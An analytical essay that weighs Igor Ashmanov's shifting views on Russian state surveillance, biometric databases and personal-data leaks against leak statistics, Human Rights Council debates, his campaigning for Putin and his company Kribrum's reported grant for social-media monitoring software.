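According to the interview's headline, Ashmanov thinks the authorities are wrong to try to solve social problems by technical means. This fits what he said in 2020 about Perm, where companies had put up cameras as an answer to school shootings. But the complaint could apply to almost any state technology, so it is still unclear whether he opposes the bank database and the street cameras as such.

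The harm he stresses may have shifted. In 2020 he talked mostly about privacy, discrimination and officials grading citizens, while leaks are more prominent in the later interview. But he had already complained that the companies in Perm were gathering personal data on a mass scale, and the interview also covers fraud, so leaks were an obvious subject. The Russian verb in the summary, *сливаются*, usually suggests that someone with access is passing the data on, not that a hacker has broken in. If he chose the word, rather than an editor, he was thinking of dishonest insiders like the ones at Sberbank and Yandex Food.

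His position on blame has hardly changed. In the later interview he faults "the authorities", but as in 2020 he treats the state as mistaken and does not accuse it of wanting to control people.

In 2020, Ashmanov proposed a digital code that included a right to stay out of the digital sphere. He complains that nobody answers for leaks, so he presumably also wants someone to be punished for them, which would not conflict with that right. Nothing suggests that he has stopped supporting it.

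### Does nobody answer for leaks?

Recent figures support him on the scale of the leaks. Rostelecom counted more than 370 million leaked records about Russians in 2026, according to Черников in *В «Ростелекоме» заявили об утечке 370 млн записей о россиянах*. About two thirds were old records that had been repackaged and recirculated, which leaves over 120 million new ones.

CNews' *Российские компании научились защищаться* (2026) gives a much lower count for January to June: 54 new databases with 24.3 million lines. Hackers published four times as many databases in 2025, with 22 times as many lines. If the 2025 figures cover the whole year, new databases are appearing at half the 2025 rate, not the quarter given in the headline, and new lines at about an eleventh. The two counts probably use different methods and periods, but even the lower one is large for a country of fewer than 150 million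 people.

He exaggerates when he says that nobody is held responsible for leaks. Церковный reports in *Роскомнадзор не выявил повторных утечек персональных данных с начала 2025 года* that between the start of 2025 and August 2026 Roskomnadzor opened 52 investigations into leaks, carried out five unscheduled inspections and brought 40 administrative charges. That is roughly one charge for every seven databases that hackers published, based on CNews' figures. The comparison is crude, because one leak can lead to several charges and some databases may be impossible to trace to a company, but it suggests that most leaks go unpunished.

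### The Council and leaked data

Kirill Kabanov, another member of the Human Rights Council and head of the National Anti-Corruption Committee, had raised the same problem with Putin at the council's meeting of 7 December 2022. Meduza's *Putin welcomes idea of criminalizing leaked personal data use* describes two proposals he made, both of which Putin welcomed.

Kabanov wanted to fine companies that lose personal data a percentage of their annual revenue. At the time, courts could impose no more than 60,000 roubles (about $960), the amount Yandex Food and Gemotest, a chain of medical laboratories, were each fined for their leaks. The Ministry of Digital Development had suggested 1 per cent of revenue that April. Under that proposal, a company with annual revenue of 10 billion roubles would be fined 100 million roubles, nearly 1,700 times the existing maximum.

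He also wanted to make it a crime to use leaked data. Putin compared people who use it to buyers of stolen goods, who ought to know what they are getting. But investigative journalists in Russia depend on such data. Meduza and Current Time, a Russian-language broadcaster, used the Yandex Food leak to identify the new partner of Putin's daughter Maria Vorontsova, and Meduza used Gemotest's data to investigate the son of former president Dmitry Medvedev. A broad ban could also apply to people who expose leaks, such as the volunteer who bought a month of Moscow's camera records about herself.

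Putin's comparison is somewhat persuasive, since each new use of a leaked medical record can hurt the patient again. A law could address this harm and still make an exception for reporting in the public interest. Without that exception, the law also protects officials' families, who have more to hide from journalists than most people do.

Both ideas became law in November 2024, although a company faces a revenue-based fine only if it leaks data repeatedly. Roskomnadzor says it has found no repeat leaks since the start of 2025, so it would have had no grounds to seek such a fine. Ashmanov's complaint is therefore stronger as a criticism of how the penalties work in practice than of the law as written.

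### Fadeyev's warnings

By 2026 the Council's chair, Valery Fadeyev, was saying things close to what Ashmanov had said in 2020. In June he went through the articles of the constitution that he thought digital technology was eroding. One guarantees equal rights, yet tens of millions of Russians are not online. He recalled that during the pandemic some schoolchildren had climbed trees with aerials to get a signal for their lessons. Ashmanov had made much the same point in his remark about people without smartphones losing their rights.

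Fadeyev then turned to the articles on private life, which forbid collecting information about a person without consent. РАПСИ quotes him as saying that it is now easy to compile a bigger file on anyone than the KGB had, and that people consent only "formally", by pressing a button. He wondered whether these articles still worked or no longer matched the way people live. He did not want to rush into changing the constitution and asked only for a serious discussion.

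He repeated the comparison in a November interview with the state broadcaster RT, calling surveillance and manipulation a reality. Life.ru receives money from the Ministry of Digital Development, but its *«КГБ и представить не мог»* (2026) relayed his warning, so criticism of this kind was evidently still acceptable.

It was also vague about who was to blame. The people Fadeyev named in June were Americans: Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, and Alex Karp and Peter Thiel of the data-analysis company Palantir, whose writings he linked to "digital totalitarianism". His Russian example of a digital monopoly was Moscow's taxis. In РАПСИ's account he did not mention the Unified Biometric System or the police, although the police can compile a file on a person more easily than a taxi company can. Fadeyev's warnings don't show what Ashmanov thinks, since the two men may not agree.

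The emphasis on foreign companies fits the direction of Russian policy. Martynova and Shcherbovich (2024), in *Digital transformation in Russia*, describe a turn from using technology to provide public services towards securing "technological sovereignty", including sovereign control of the Russian part of the internet. Sovereignty and privacy are easy to confuse when an American company collects the data, but the difference becomes clear when the state collects it. A database on Russian servers, run by a Russian state company, fully satisfies a demand for sovereignty even if nobody in it has consented.

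### Campaigning for Putin

Ashmanov's ties to the state are better documented than his later views on biometrics. On 30 November 2026, he was still speaking as a member of the Presidential Human Rights Council and said that Putin might meet its members around 11 December, according to РБК's *В СПЧ рассказали, когда пройдет следующая встреча с Путиным* (2026).

He has also served as an authorised representative of Putin, one of the people who campaign on a candidate's behalf. The evidence for 2018 is good, because the Swiss government's sanctions entry and a list kept by Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation both report it, and OpenSanctions reproduces both. The Swiss entry calls him a "confidant" of Putin during the campaign, and the French one puts him in Putin's close entourage. These are probably translations of *доверенное лицо* (literally "trusted person"), the ordinary Russian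 term for an authorised representative, and are not evidence that he is personally close to Putin.

The Foundation's list of "war enablers" is the only source for the claim that he took on the role again for the 2024 election. The Foundation is a political opponent of Putin, but it cites Putin's own election website, so the claim is probably right.

None of this shows that he changed his mind. He campaigned for Putin in 2018 and still criticised digitalisation two years later, so campaigning again in 2024 does not mean he had stopped objecting to it. The Swiss government also accuses him of justifying the invasion of Ukraine, spreading propaganda and calling for stronger wartime censorship. These accusations concern the war and what people may publish about it, so they do not show what he thinks about banks storing their clients' facial data.

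### The grant to Kribrum

According to the Foundation's list, Kribrum also received a grant from the Ministry of Digital Development in 2022 to develop "Kribrum. OSINT". OSINT stands for open-source intelligence, which means gathering information from public sources. The software analyses social media to identify users' "destructive" actions. No second source confirms the grant, and the list does not give its size. But the list names the ministry, the year and the product, which makes the report more credible than a general accusation.

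If the account of the grant is accurate, the money brought Ashmanov's company closer to the state. Kribrum's earlier brand tracking mostly meant measuring what the public as a whole was saying, while software that looks for destructive behaviour has to pick out particular people.

### A critic of surveillance who sells monitoring software

This leaves Ashmanov open to a charge of inconsistency. In October 2020 he feared that officials who could track people would begin to grade them. Sorting users into destructive and harmless is a form of grading, and his company has developed software for it, apparently with public money. "Destructive" could mean encouraging suicide or planning a school shooting, but an official could also apply it to criticism of the war. Even the most sympathetic use, scanning teenagers' posts for signs of a future attacker, is hard to reconcile with the later interview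 because it is a technical answer to a social problem.

Ashmanov's best available reply, though he is not on record as making it, is that public posts differ from compulsory biometric data. People choose whether to post and what to say, and they know that strangers may read it. They can also use a false name or delete what they wrote. A pupil in a corridor full of cameras has none of these options, and neither does a client whose bank sent their facial data to a state database without asking.

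This is a good defence of Kribrum's work for brands, because a bank that wants to know how many people are complaining about its app does not need their names. It is a weaker defence of software that looks for individuals, because a collection of public facts can reveal much more than each fact alone. The camera records that Roskomsvoboda's volunteer bought are one example. Years of someone's posts can also reveal their politics, religion and friends, although they never agreed to let anyone compile them.

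Posts can also be more sensitive than faces. A face establishes who someone is, while posts show what they think.

The police can also combine monitoring with face recognition, as they did when they saw Glukhin's protest on Telegram and then identified his face to find him. There is no evidence that they used Kribrum's software. But monitoring public posts becomes far more powerful once the police can identify anyone by their face, so a person who worries about biometrics has reason to worry about monitoring too.

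Ashmanov's views could also be consistent if he never objected to surveillance itself, only to compulsion and carelessness. Someone can trust the state to police what people publish without trusting it to design a sensible database. But this position offers little to people the state considers destructive, who have the most to fear from facial recognition cameras.

In any case, the problem did not begin in 2022. Kribrum was already ten years old when Ashmanov spoke up for schoolchildren's personal space.
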